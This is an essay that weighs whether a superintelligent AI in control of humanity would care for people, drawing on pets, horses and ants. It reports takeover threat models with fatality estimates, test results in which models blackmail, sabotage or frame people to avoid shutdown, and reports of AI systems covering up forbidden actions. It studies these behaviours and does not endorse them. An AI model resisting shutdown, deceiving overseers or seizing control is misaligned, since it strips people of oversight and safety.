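How animals behave towards people may be a better explanation. *Who turns to the human?* (2020), by Paula Pérez Fraga and colleagues, compared young dogs and pigs raised as family pets. When given an unsolvable food puzzle, the dogs turned to the person in the room, while the pigs mostly kept trying by themselves. An animal that looks to people for help would plausibly win more affection than one that ignores them, even if the second is at least as good at puzzles.

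Custom also affects whether people care for an animal, since they can treat members of the same species in opposite ways. When South Korea voted in January 2024 to end the dog-meat trade, its farms held roughly half a million dogs, while millions of others lived in Korean homes as pets. The farmed dogs had big eyes too, but their owners wanted them for meat. If an AI's fondness for humans worked this way, it might favor some people over others for reasons that had little to do with what they were like.

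### Abandonment

Pets that people love generally live well. Americans spent $30 billion on pet food in 2018 (Rosen, 2019, *Our Pets, Ourselves*). Many also pay for surgery that costs far more than a new animal.

But pets can also lose their homes. The ASPCA, an American animal charity, estimates that about 5.8 million dogs and cats entered shelters and rescue groups in the United States in 2024, and that shelters killed about 607,000. Owners had given up roughly three in ten of the animals that entered, and most of the others were strays. Some of the animals killed were too ill or dangerous to rehome, so not all of them died because nobody wanted them.

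Americans keep around 160 million dogs and cats, and each year shelters kill a number equal to about 0.4% of that total. A farmed pig, by contrast, is almost certain to die early. By this measure affection protects pets very well, although the protection ends if the owner dies, loses interest or moves into a flat that doesn't allow dogs.

The shelter figures also suggest that other things matter besides affection. In the early 1970s, by most estimates, American shelters killed more than ten million dogs and cats a year. People have probably become fonder of their pets since then, but hardly enough to explain how far that number has fallen. Charities and vets persuaded owners to sterilise their animals, which reduced unwanted litters, and shelters became much better at finding new homes.

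### Flat-faced dogs

Lorenz drew a Pekinese as his example of a dog that makes people want to care for it. Breeders have given the Pekinese, the pug and the French bulldog short muzzles and large eyes, which many buyers find very appealing. But a shorter skull has less room for the soft tissue inside it, which can block the airway.

Dan O'Neill and colleagues at the Royal Veterinary College (2021) compared the veterinary records of 2,781 French bulldogs with those of other British dogs. The French bulldogs had about 42 times the odds of having narrowed nostrils and about 31 times the odds of being diagnosed with obstructed breathing. In *Longevity of companion dog breeds*, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues (2024) used records of more than 580,000 British dogs and found that flat-faced breeds lived for a median of 11.2 years, compared with 12.8 for breeds with medium-length faces. In 2022 the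 French bulldog became the American Kennel Club's most registered breed.

People can care strongly about their dogs and still not recognise their health problems. Rowena Packer and colleagues surveyed 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs for a 2019 paper and found that the owners had very strong bonds with their dogs. About a fifth of the dogs had already had surgery for a problem connected with their body shape. Yet 71% of the owners said their dog was in very good health or the best health possible, perhaps because they regarded snoring and gasping as normal for the breed.

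The problem extends beyond flat-faced breeds. Herzog and colleagues found that more popular breeds tended to be susceptible to more genetic disorders, with a correlation of 0.58. This may be because vets have found more disorders in the breeds they see most often. Even so, the study found no sign that buyers favoured healthier or better-behaved breeds.

Affection can harm an animal when what appeals to the keeper is bad for the animal. An AI that was fond of people because they were funny or dependent on it might encourage those traits even when they made people's lives worse. It could do this without wishing anyone harm, and if it thought people were doing fine, it might not take their objections seriously.

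### Law, vets and other people

A dog whose owner dislikes it still has some protection. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires anyone responsible for an animal to take reasonable steps to meet its needs. Neighbours can report neglect, and a court can take the animal away. Vets treat illnesses that owners would not recognise, though only in animals that someone brings in. Even so, owners can usually have a healthy pet put down.

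Campaigners also act on the animals' behalf. Rosen describes advocates who want American courts to consider a pet's interests in a divorce, although the law treats pets as property. Rosen also describes rescue groups that vet adopters very strictly, including one that turned away a couple who wanted guinea pigs for their children. In Norway, an animal-protection society sued over inherited disease in Cavalier King Charles spaniels and bulldogs. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on breeding the spaniels but let bulldog breeding continue.

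Affection partly explains why the law protects pets, since voters and judges have pets too, but the law has not always protected people's favourite animals first. Britain's first national law against animal cruelty, passed in 1822, covered cattle, horses and sheep, and Parliament did not extend it to dogs until 1835. People can evidently think cruelty is wrong without being fond of the victim, and an AI might protect humans for a similar reason.

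But these safeguards work because other people can overrule a pet's owner. Nobody could overrule a single superintelligence in full control of humans. If several AIs shared power, one that cared enough to interfere might stop another from mistreating people. Humans could plead their own case far better than any dog could, but dogs are protected by people who have the power to take them away from their owners. Humans would probably have no such outsider to protect them, which makes their situation worse than a pet's.

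An AI's lack of evolved fondness mostly makes its treatment of humans harder to predict, because we could then infer almost nothing about it from the comfortable lives of pets. If an AI did become as fond of humans as people are of their dogs, most of the humans it kept might well be safe and comfortable. But some could be like a French bulldog whose owner loves it and doesn't notice that it is struggling to breathe.

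## Could an AI care for humans without that evolved affection?

An AI might come to care about humans differently from the way people came to care about dogs. Developers might train concern into it, or it might absorb some from the human writing it learns from. Humans in its custody would need it to behave reliably more than they would need it to have feelings. If an AI kept people alive and well for their own sake, and continued to when nobody could force it to, it would be a caring keeper even if it felt nothing.

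### Horses and pandas

*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* argues that the survival of horses after cars and tractors replaced them gives humans little reason for hope. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote it for the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The number of horses fell by over 80% from its peak around 1910. A fall of that size among humans would be the worst event in history, and it happened to horses while they still had some uses on farms and in sport. The horses that remained were either useful or belonged to people who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could not stay useful to a superintelligence, because it could rearrange the same matter and energy into something that served its purposes better. Human survival would then depend on whether it cared about humans, which they consider unlikely if developers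 rush.

They also imagine an artificial horse that is cheaper to own, more fun to ride and more affectionate than a real one. If people could have bought one, even fewer real horses would have survived. An AI that was fond of something about humans, such as their conversation, might similarly find a better source of it.

The history of horses is also somewhat encouraging. Their numbers in the United States kept falling until about 1960, by which time every horse alive in 1910 would have died of old age anyway, so owners could bring about much of the decline by breeding fewer foals. Numbers then rose again as more Americans could afford a horse for pleasure, and people kept millions of horses that did no work because they were fond of them. An AI that could support humans with a trivial share of its resources might resemble those owners, but only if it had some fondness for humans to begin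 with.

Another hope is that an AI would protect humans as conservationists protect wildlife. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the wish to preserve nature a contingent human drive that an AI would probably not share. They add that humans apply it unevenly. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice, and many people would gladly exterminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Even nature lovers might alter botflies so that the larvae no longer caused agony as they ate their way out of a living host. An AI with a similar drive might want to alter the humans it preserved.

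The patchiness of conservation may matter less for humans than for earwigs. Nearly everything in an AI's training text is by and about humans, so a conservation-minded AI would be unlikely to overlook them. But people notice mosquitoes and still have little wish to conserve them, because they regard them mainly as a danger. An AI that regarded humans the same way would have little wish to conserve them either.

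### What keeping humans would cost

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more hopeful about survival, mainly because keeping humans alive would take so little of an AI's resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt assumes that an AI in full control would probably expand its industry very quickly, which would kill humans as a by-product unless it made some effort to avoid this. It might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the planet apart for materials. Working around humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could go on to use the matter and energy of a vast number of other galaxies, so Greenblatt estimates that the delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually have.

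The earth's share of the sun's light is of the same order, at slightly less than half a billionth. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors and left a gap for the earth would lose only that fraction of the power.

An AI would keep humans alive if it were willing to give up a larger share of its resources than keeping them alive required. For example, if this required a billionth of its resources and the AI were willing to give up a millionth, it would need to use only a thousandth of what it was willing to give up.

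However, an AI with very slight concern for people might leave them in a bunker on a dead planet, because preserving the earth would take more resources than keeping them alive in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take even less, which Greenblatt thinks might be only a trillionth of the available resources.

Greenblatt describes three situations in which slight concern would not save people. An AI might be impatient. If the value it placed on any result halved with each year of waiting, a month's delay would lose it almost 6% of everything it wanted, and concern for humans worth a millionth of that total would not outweigh the loss. Several AIs might be racing to expand, so that any one that stopped to protect humans would fall behind. Or an AI might never get round to protecting humans, as people and organisations seldom do a good job of things that matter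 to them only a billionth as much as their main work.

A commenter under the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) raises Yudkowsky's well-known reply to the argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so would take few of its resources. For someone with five billion dollars, the earth's share of sunlight corresponds to about two dollars, and billionaires don't give two dollars to just anyone who wants it. But eight billion people would want it, and paying them all would take sixteen billion dollars. Humanity would be a single large case, more like the Apollo 11 rocket engines that Jeff Bezos paid to have raised from the Atlantic. The commenter also mentions the engines, and observes that people who benefit from a billionaire's whims don't get to choose what they receive.

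### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about 50% of people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Greenblatt describes the notes as rough, but they include the reasoning behind these numbers.

Industrial expansion accounts for the largest part of the risk. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about 20% likely that a slight motive would fail for one of the reasons above. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. After small adjustments, mostly for AIs that care much more than slightly, there is about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. An AI that actively wanted humans dead adds about 4% to the chance of extinction, and the takeover itself adds about 5%.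 The takeover could also kill a quarter of the population without causing extinction, which is the danger from weak AI that worried Christiano.

The 85% depends partly on motives other than concern for humans. Others who cared about humans, such as aliens the AI met later, might compensate it for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt also allows for more speculative bargains with parties the AI could never contact.

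One reader who shared much of the reasoning put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%. Using that estimate in Greenblatt's calculation would reduce the chance of a sufficient motive from about 70% to about 10%, and most people would then die in most takeovers. The two disagree mostly about the chance of slight care, and neither has much evidence for their estimate.

The reader mainly argues that getting an AI to care about humans in the right way is difficult, and that developers who could do it would probably also have prevented the takeover. If an AI has seized power, its training has probably failed in other respects too. This is a good reason to lower the 85%, but perhaps not so far, because training can succeed in one respect and fail in another, just as a politician can seize power illegally and still not want the public to starve.

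### Would an AI have any reason to exploit humans?

Hens live badly because people want their eggs. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a technologically mature superintelligence, by contrast, would have no use for humans, and so would run no process that made their lives bad as a side effect. Conquered peoples and lower classes have also suffered because someone profited from their labour, and that reason would disappear too.

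The essay argues that an AI which kept humans at all would probably keep them well. Human keepers often lack the skill or staff to look after animals properly. A superintelligence would be limited only by matter and energy, so it could make human lives about as good as the resources it gave them allowed. Humans would permanently lose only power and almost all of the universe they might otherwise have settled.

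Such care requires the AI to be slightly on humanity's side from the start. The essay suggests that learning from human writing, or partly successful training, might be enough. It compares the AI's attitude with how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few would want to let it die out or treat it badly if protecting it was completely safe and required almost nothing of them. One commenter objects that the balance is fragile, because humans would die out if the AI valued them a little less, and the AI would share real power with them if it valued them a little more.

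Humans in AI custody would be better off than hens in one respect, because they would not be kept for a product. But a curious AI might still want them as research subjects. Another commenter thinks an AI might keep humans to trade them to aliens or to demonstrate that it can be trusted. Either purpose would give the AI a reason to keep people alive, but only in whatever condition suited the buyer or the audience. If humans survived because they were useful, they could also be exploited.

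The essay is also about "the future of humanity", which may not include anyone now living. In the discussion below it, the author accepts that a stingy AI could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Some zoos similarly value a population above its individual members.

### Why slight care might not buy a good life

Soares (So8res) replied to Greenblatt on Twitter that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that existing people would probably not be the best way to satisfy them. He was glad they agreed on a point he considers more important, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humans, at best, as "something like zoo animals".

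In a longer version of the argument in the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with millions of preferences, including a very weak one for "free people getting what they want". The AI might spend a billionth of the universe on that preference. They still expect the result to be bad, because the phrase can mean so many things. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions.

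An AI that wanted to preserve humans might still distort them. Preferences interact, so if the AI also disliked some human trait, it would have a reason to remove that trait. In an older thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, an AI shares every human value except a liking for novelty, and the outcome is still terrible because it gives people the same best possible day over and over.

Greenblatt's argument is mainly about whether humans would survive, and Soares's is mainly about how well they would live, so both could be largely correct. For example, an AI could use a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive in conditions they would hate.

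However, a long list of bad interpretations doesn't show that an AI is likely to adopt one. Babysitters could misunderstand "look after my children this evening" in countless ways, but they rarely do, because they learned what the words mean from other people. Language models also learn from people. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because human text plays such a large part in its training. An AI that learned the human concept of care would probably learn most of its qualifications too.

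Yudkowsky and Soares would answer, correctly, that understanding a concept is different from being motivated by it. Con artists, for example, understand kindness very well. But if an AI did come to be motivated by a human concept, it would be less likely to interpret that concept bizarrely than to make an ordinary human mistake, like the owner who loves a French bulldog and thinks its gasping is normal.

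### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, said in a talk in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any capable AI to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he thinks it is a mistake for people to try to dominate it. He proposes maternal instincts because a baby and its mother are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He thinks most AIs with these instincts would not want to get rid of them, because they would not want humans to die.

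By December 2025, Hinton was saying that evolution put a huge amount of work into letting the baby control the mother (TMTPost, *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, 2025). The interviewer, Zhao (2025), recalls his example that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying. In Archer's account, pets benefit from this same kind of response, which evolved for children. Hinton in effect proposes to build it into AI deliberately.

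TechCentral.ie reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. It adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that this would not guarantee how it behaved once its incentives changed. It also calls maternal instinct a mythologised idea that poorly fits the varied experiences of real mothers. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li has also disagreed with Hinton.

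An AI's lack of the chemistry behind affection matters only if nothing else can do the same job. A ventilator, for example, moves air into the lungs without muscles. The point about incentives is stronger, because custody would remove most of the incentives an AI now has to treat people well. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that treats people badly, but humans in custody could not.

Hinton's claim that an AI would keep its maternal instinct applies a general argument. An agent that wants something has a reason not to stop wanting it, since it would then get less of it. The argument is strongest for a dominant motive. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a weak preference for human freedom to disappear once an AI starts to examine and modify itself. People do something similar when they decide that a sentimental attachment is making them act foolishly. An AI would therefore be much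 more likely to keep its concern for humans if that concern was central to its aims than if it was one impulse among many.

A baby's control over its mother is also limited. Its crying can bring food, but it can't refuse a bath or a vaccination, and its mother decides nearly everything else in its life. People accept this because babies can't run their own lives and will eventually grow up. Hinton's scheme would permanently put competent adults in the position of infants. This might well protect them better than a pet's position would, but they would still lose their autonomy.

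### Training as domestication

The Human Progress article *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares training AI to breeding dogs. Natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, but breeders mostly produced friendly dogs by not breeding those that bit people. The article argues that AI systems resemble dogs in this respect because humans choose which ones to develop and release, and customers want them to be safe and cooperative. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, however, thinks competition between companies and armies amounts to natural selection, which would make AI selfish too.

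The comparison with dogs gives some reason not to expect hostility, but an AI with no aggression could still be indifferent to people. Domestication also works only while the breeder controls reproduction, and the article notes that animals which escape this control become feral. For AI, the equivalent is control over training, and people have already begun to hand some of it over. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents devised training methods to correct faults in other models, and that their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. An AI that had taken custody of humans would presumably control all further training itself.

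### Does trained concern hold in new situations?

No experiment can put an AI in control of humanity, but researchers can test whether good behaviour carries over from training to situations that look very different. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on older versions of Claude. The tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

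Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much text.

The researchers then used training examples less similar to the tests, in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma but didn't have to act itself. This worked about as well as the best of the earlier training with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than giving only examples of it.

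These results count against the view that training produces only narrow habits. If training on advice to strangers can change how a model acts when it faces deletion, concern for people might also extend to situations outside its training. But in one test, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behavior may depend partly on the name. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

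Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could go through identical alignment training and come out with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had read beforehand. Developers could use this to instil better values, but it also means that good behaviour during training doesn't establish which values a model has. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice, and that the reasons for its behaviour may lead it to act very differently once it has more options.

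Later evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder for researchers to find out why a model behaved well. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since some training does carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet count on it.

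Chen and colleagues report more encouraging results for faults that researchers know how to measure. Their AI agents tried to correct ten such faults, including deception and flattery, and the best corrections also worked in tests the agents had not used and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Nobody has a comparable measure of how an AI would treat people it no longer needed or had reason to fear. A model might pass every existing test because it cares about people or because its training rewarded good behavior, and only the first would protect humans in its custody.

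In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what an average person would, but is very worried about future systems. If this assessment is fair, current models make slight concern for humans look more plausible than it did when people could only speculate, but they are weak evidence about an AI that trains its own successors.

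### Principles and tests for the treatment of weaker beings

An AI might also protect humans on principle, as legislators protected cattle without being fond of them. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, each with a subjective level of confidence. Van Belle states that no empirical evidence supports these conjectures.

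Van Belle has high confidence in the principle of treating weaker beings as one hopes stronger beings will treat oneself. An AI that expected a more capable successor would have a reason to be kind to humans. Van Belle is also confident that such an AI would give the benefit of the doubt to beings that may be able to suffer, and would preserve humans in case they have qualities it can't reproduce. But Van Belle also has high confidence in the principle that beings with less sentience get fewer rights and resources, and little confidence that greater sentience brings greater kindness or that an AI would feel it owed its makers anything.

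Human behavior offers little support for the first of these principles. Many people have believed in gods far above them, and some have feared superior aliens, but little evidence suggests that this made them treat pigs better. An AI might have better grounds for expecting a successor, but it would also need to think that the successor would care how the AI had behaved.

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a way to observe such conduct, called the Shepherd Test, which is modelled on how humans treat animals. In one version, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot's rewards depend only on how well the household runs, so researchers can see whether it helps the weaker machines anyway. The paper reports no results.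 Its formal criterion is odd because, to pass, an AI must score highly on using and controlling weaker agents and show only limited care for them. An AI that simply looked after them would fail. The criterion therefore measures how closely an AI resembles human keepers, not whether it would be a good keeper.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. Newer and more capable models did not consistently condemn more of the statements. In another experiment, four models were asked to continue sentences about killing or eating animals. They refused about 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but most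 of them usually complied when it was a pig, cow or chicken.

The models had evidently learned human customs, including arbitrary ones. This partly supports the animal advocates who say that AI learns from how people treat animals. It also supports the hope that concern for humans carries over from human writing to AI, since people treat human life as extremely important in that same writing. When seven models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, and they favoured humans more strongly than human adults did.

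The models might be following the rule that humans matter most or the rule that the most capable beings do. The two rules agree in almost everything people have written, because humans have never lived beside anything more capable than themselves. Jotautaitė and colleagues separated them with a dilemma in which a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for only one. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, all seven models showed no preference. When the chimpanzee was more able, five of the seven chose the chimpanzee, while people in an earlier study had favoured the human regardless of mental ability.

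The dilemma drew attention to mental ability, which may have led the models to give it more weight, and all the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Choosing who gets scarce medicine also differs from deciding whether to devote a billionth of one's resources to humans. But a superintelligence that had learned to rank beings by ability would put itself and other AIs above humans whenever their interests conflicted. It could have learned this from people who never imagined that the rule would apply to them.

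## Is the gap between AI and humans like the gap between humans and animals?

A keeper can be far ahead of the kept in one respect and barely ahead in another, so an AI that ranked beings by ability would have to decide which abilities to count. People who predict that humans will be to AI as ants are to humans talk as if the capability gap were a single distance. For life in custody, the most important differences are in language, the range of concepts each side can grasp, speed of thought, the ability to copy oneself, and knowledge of what the other side needs.

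### A million ants for $5 a day

When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humans rather than kill them, a common reply is "We don't trade with ants". Grace (2023) asks why we don't, and argues that ants could do useful things for us, almost none of which we can force them to do. If they would cooperate, they could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue to cracks, keep other insects off crops, and leave a kitchen before its owner used poison. Most people assume instead that ants have nothing to sell, or that we could take it if they had.

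Grace then estimates the cost of having ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 mg a day, so a million ants need 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3 if they will take sugar. Grace allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, and a colony that took three weeks to strip a 1.5 kg bandicoot would move about 70 g a day. That is probably more than the crumbs on the cafeteria floor, so the ants could clean it for about $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. The estimate is loose because nobody counted the ants on the bandicoot. But a cafeteria floor is easy for people to clean, and ants would have a much bigger advantage inside a pipe.

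Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts and memory to keep a promise for five minutes. But humans and AI can already communicate, since people give language models instructions in plain English. The language gap between humans and AI is far narrower than the one between humans and any animal, and it will probably stay narrow, because a more capable AI should be better at talking to people.

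Grace argues that a useful bargain needs very few shared ideas, so humans could bargain with an AI even if it had some thoughts that no human sentence could express. For example, if we could tell ants to go somewhere else or die, we would use much less poison.

But being able to talk doesn't give humans anything to trade. Grace concedes that humans will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do many things that people can't, while an AI might eventually do everything that people do. Grace is hopeful partly because an AI could become very powerful while humans were still better at a few odd jobs.

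Humans might also be unreliable partners. If an AI told people to leave a valley or die, most might leave, but some would feel insulted and spend their lives wrecking the AI's machines, even with no hope of winning. If the AI couldn't tell who these people were, it might refuse to deal with anyone. Shops have a similar problem with thieves but stay open because they can watch customers and each theft is a small loss. The risk of sabotage would probably lead an AI to keep humans away from anything fragile, but not to rule out trade altogether.

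### Monkeys that barter

Some animals bargain with people. Around the Uluwatu Temple in Bali, long-tailed macaques snatch visitors' belongings and return them for food. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (Leca, Gunst and colleagues, 2021) covers 273 days of observation in a population of 333 monkeys. Temple staff offer a raw egg, a cracker or a bag of fruit, and the monkey takes it, rejects it or waits for more. Juveniles completed the exchange in 72% of attempts and adults in 92%.

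Older monkeys also know what to steal. People tried to buy back 99% of the stolen phones, cameras and wallets, but only 8% of the empty containers. When experimenters offered adults a choice between a hat or shoe and a phone or pair of glasses, they took the more valuable item in 70 of 80 trials. Juveniles did so in 45 of 80, which is close to chance. Adults also waited for more food before giving up a valuable item, and were more likely to refuse the food they liked least.

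A macaque doesn't know what a phone is for, but it can trade one because it has learned that people will give a lot to get it back. Humans could likewise deal with an AI whose purposes they didn't understand, as long as they could find out what it would trade for. Unlike macaques, which swap one thing for another on the spot, humans could also make promises, such as agreeing to leave a valley next spring in return for medicine now. In *All of Benquo's Comments + Replies*, a page from an online forum, Benquo holds that most animals can't make or understand explicit agreements, though another commenter replies that some kinds of agreement with animals are possible.

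The monkeys' trade is closer to ransom than to commerce, because they sell visitors' own property back to them. It also depends on people tolerating it. The staff feed the monkeys every day anyway, and could presumably trap them if they wanted the thefts to stop.

### Why a bargain needs guarantees

The economic law of comparative advantage seems to imply that the weaker side will always have something to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the law in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours, so both gain even though Freedonia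 makes both goods faster.

But the arithmetic holds only if the Sylvanians go on living and working. Freedonia would do better to seize their land if it could get more from the land than from trading with them. Humans need land and sunlight too, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could use sunlight to produce more of what an AI wanted than the AI could. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* imagines an AI that could make 500 cat videos with the energy a person uses to make one. The paper concludes that trade alone protects nobody, and that the AI will trade with people who already have guarantees that protect them.

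Bargaining could improve the lives of humans whom an AI had already decided to keep. Parents may pay a child to wash the car even though a car wash would do it better. The child gets real money, but the parents would have provided dinner anyway. Similarly, an AI with even slight concern for people might pay them for their songs or company.

### Humans who serve ants

Language would also help less if the most important things an AI did were beyond human understanding. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a true superintelligence would probably have options that humans couldn't imagine. Since humans can't give examples of such options, Conitzer puts humans in the AI's place and ants in the humans' place. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans want to do what ants would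 like. Seven short fictional memoirs by these humans describe how it might go.

In one memoir, humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that stretch as far as the eye can see, and drop them beside colonies in order to spear them. Now and then an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which genuinely saddens the humans. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, and nobody could explain it to them. (Some ants herd aphids for their honeydew, but presumably without any idea of farming.)

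The ants might try to prevent such schemes by allowing only actions they could recognise. In another memoir, humans are living under this rule when a deadly fungus arrives. They identify the fungus and lead infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal because no ant could understand the work. Many colonies collapse. Humans who are only allowed to give advice can't help either, because they can't explain infection to an ant.

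Other humans may do anything except change the Ant Hill, which is sacred. To protect the ants, they fill Mars with laboratories and work on steering the Earth to safety as the sun evolves. The ants stay where they are, although they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like a few ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants can watch other colonies develop quickly.

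The ants have shaped what these keepers want, so the keepers are neither cruel nor indifferent. Even so, the ants can't tell good treatment from bad. To them, it looks like a rescue when the anteater farmers kill an anteater, and like an abduction when the humans who are fighting the fungus lead a nestmate away. Wild animals are already in this position. In England, conservationists have caught badgers in cage traps to vaccinate them against tuberculosis and cullers have done so to shoot them, and a trapped badger can't know which group has caught it.

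### Can people understand anything that an AI can?

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch denies that humans could ever be to AI as insects are to humans. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a certain basic set of operations can do whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Human brains have such a set, so they can think anything an AI can, except where speed and memory limit them, and technology can remove those limits.

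Deutsch also holds that humans can explain anything that has an explanation, so an AI could not have a higher kind of understanding. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces a passage from one of Deutsch's books in which he replies that a world only superhumans could explain would be no better than a world of myths and gods. He adds that people have always extended their minds with tools, and quotes Einstein's remark that "my pencil and I are more clever than I".

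The claim about computation is much better supported than the claim about explanation. Computer scientists have a precise theory of what it takes to run any program, but nobody has a comparable theory of what it takes to explain anything. Deutsch partly concedes this in Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, where he says that nobody can prove anything about human-level AI without a theory of it.

Running a program is also different from understanding it. One commenter on the passage about Rees notes that a kindergartner could learn the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for. The reply to Rees isn't convincing either. Quantum phenomena had an explanation even when the cleverest animals on earth couldn't grasp it, and nothing about that was supernatural. Deutsch would say that those animals couldn't explain anything, whereas humans can. He may be right that no further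 step exists, but people who lacked some higher ability would have trouble noticing that it was missing.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel raises a more practical doubt. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, meaning they couldn't do things like total a bank deposit slip. Patel asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could if they learned enough of the surrounding culture, much as his own relatives had to learn languages they never expected to speak. Even if he is right, the ability to understand an AI keeper's plan after decades of study doesn't help people much if the AI will act long before then.

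Conitzer considers a view close to Deutsch's, that a superintelligence would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime's work. Conitzer doubts this, partly because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of what a mind can do. Conitzer also cites the fact that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. That is weak evidence, because physicists who can't picture what an electron is doing can still design lasers and teach the theory to students, whereas ants can't use or teach the theory of infection.

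Conitzer also assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are and that people can interact with the AI only by talking to it, while Deutsch assumes that people can add whatever hardware they need. An AI that kept humans in custody would decide which assumption was true. It could narrow the gap by letting people extend their minds, or keep it open by forbidding this, perhaps to stop them from building a rival. Zoos don't have this choice, because they have no way yet to extend a gorilla's mind enough for it to understand its own medical records.

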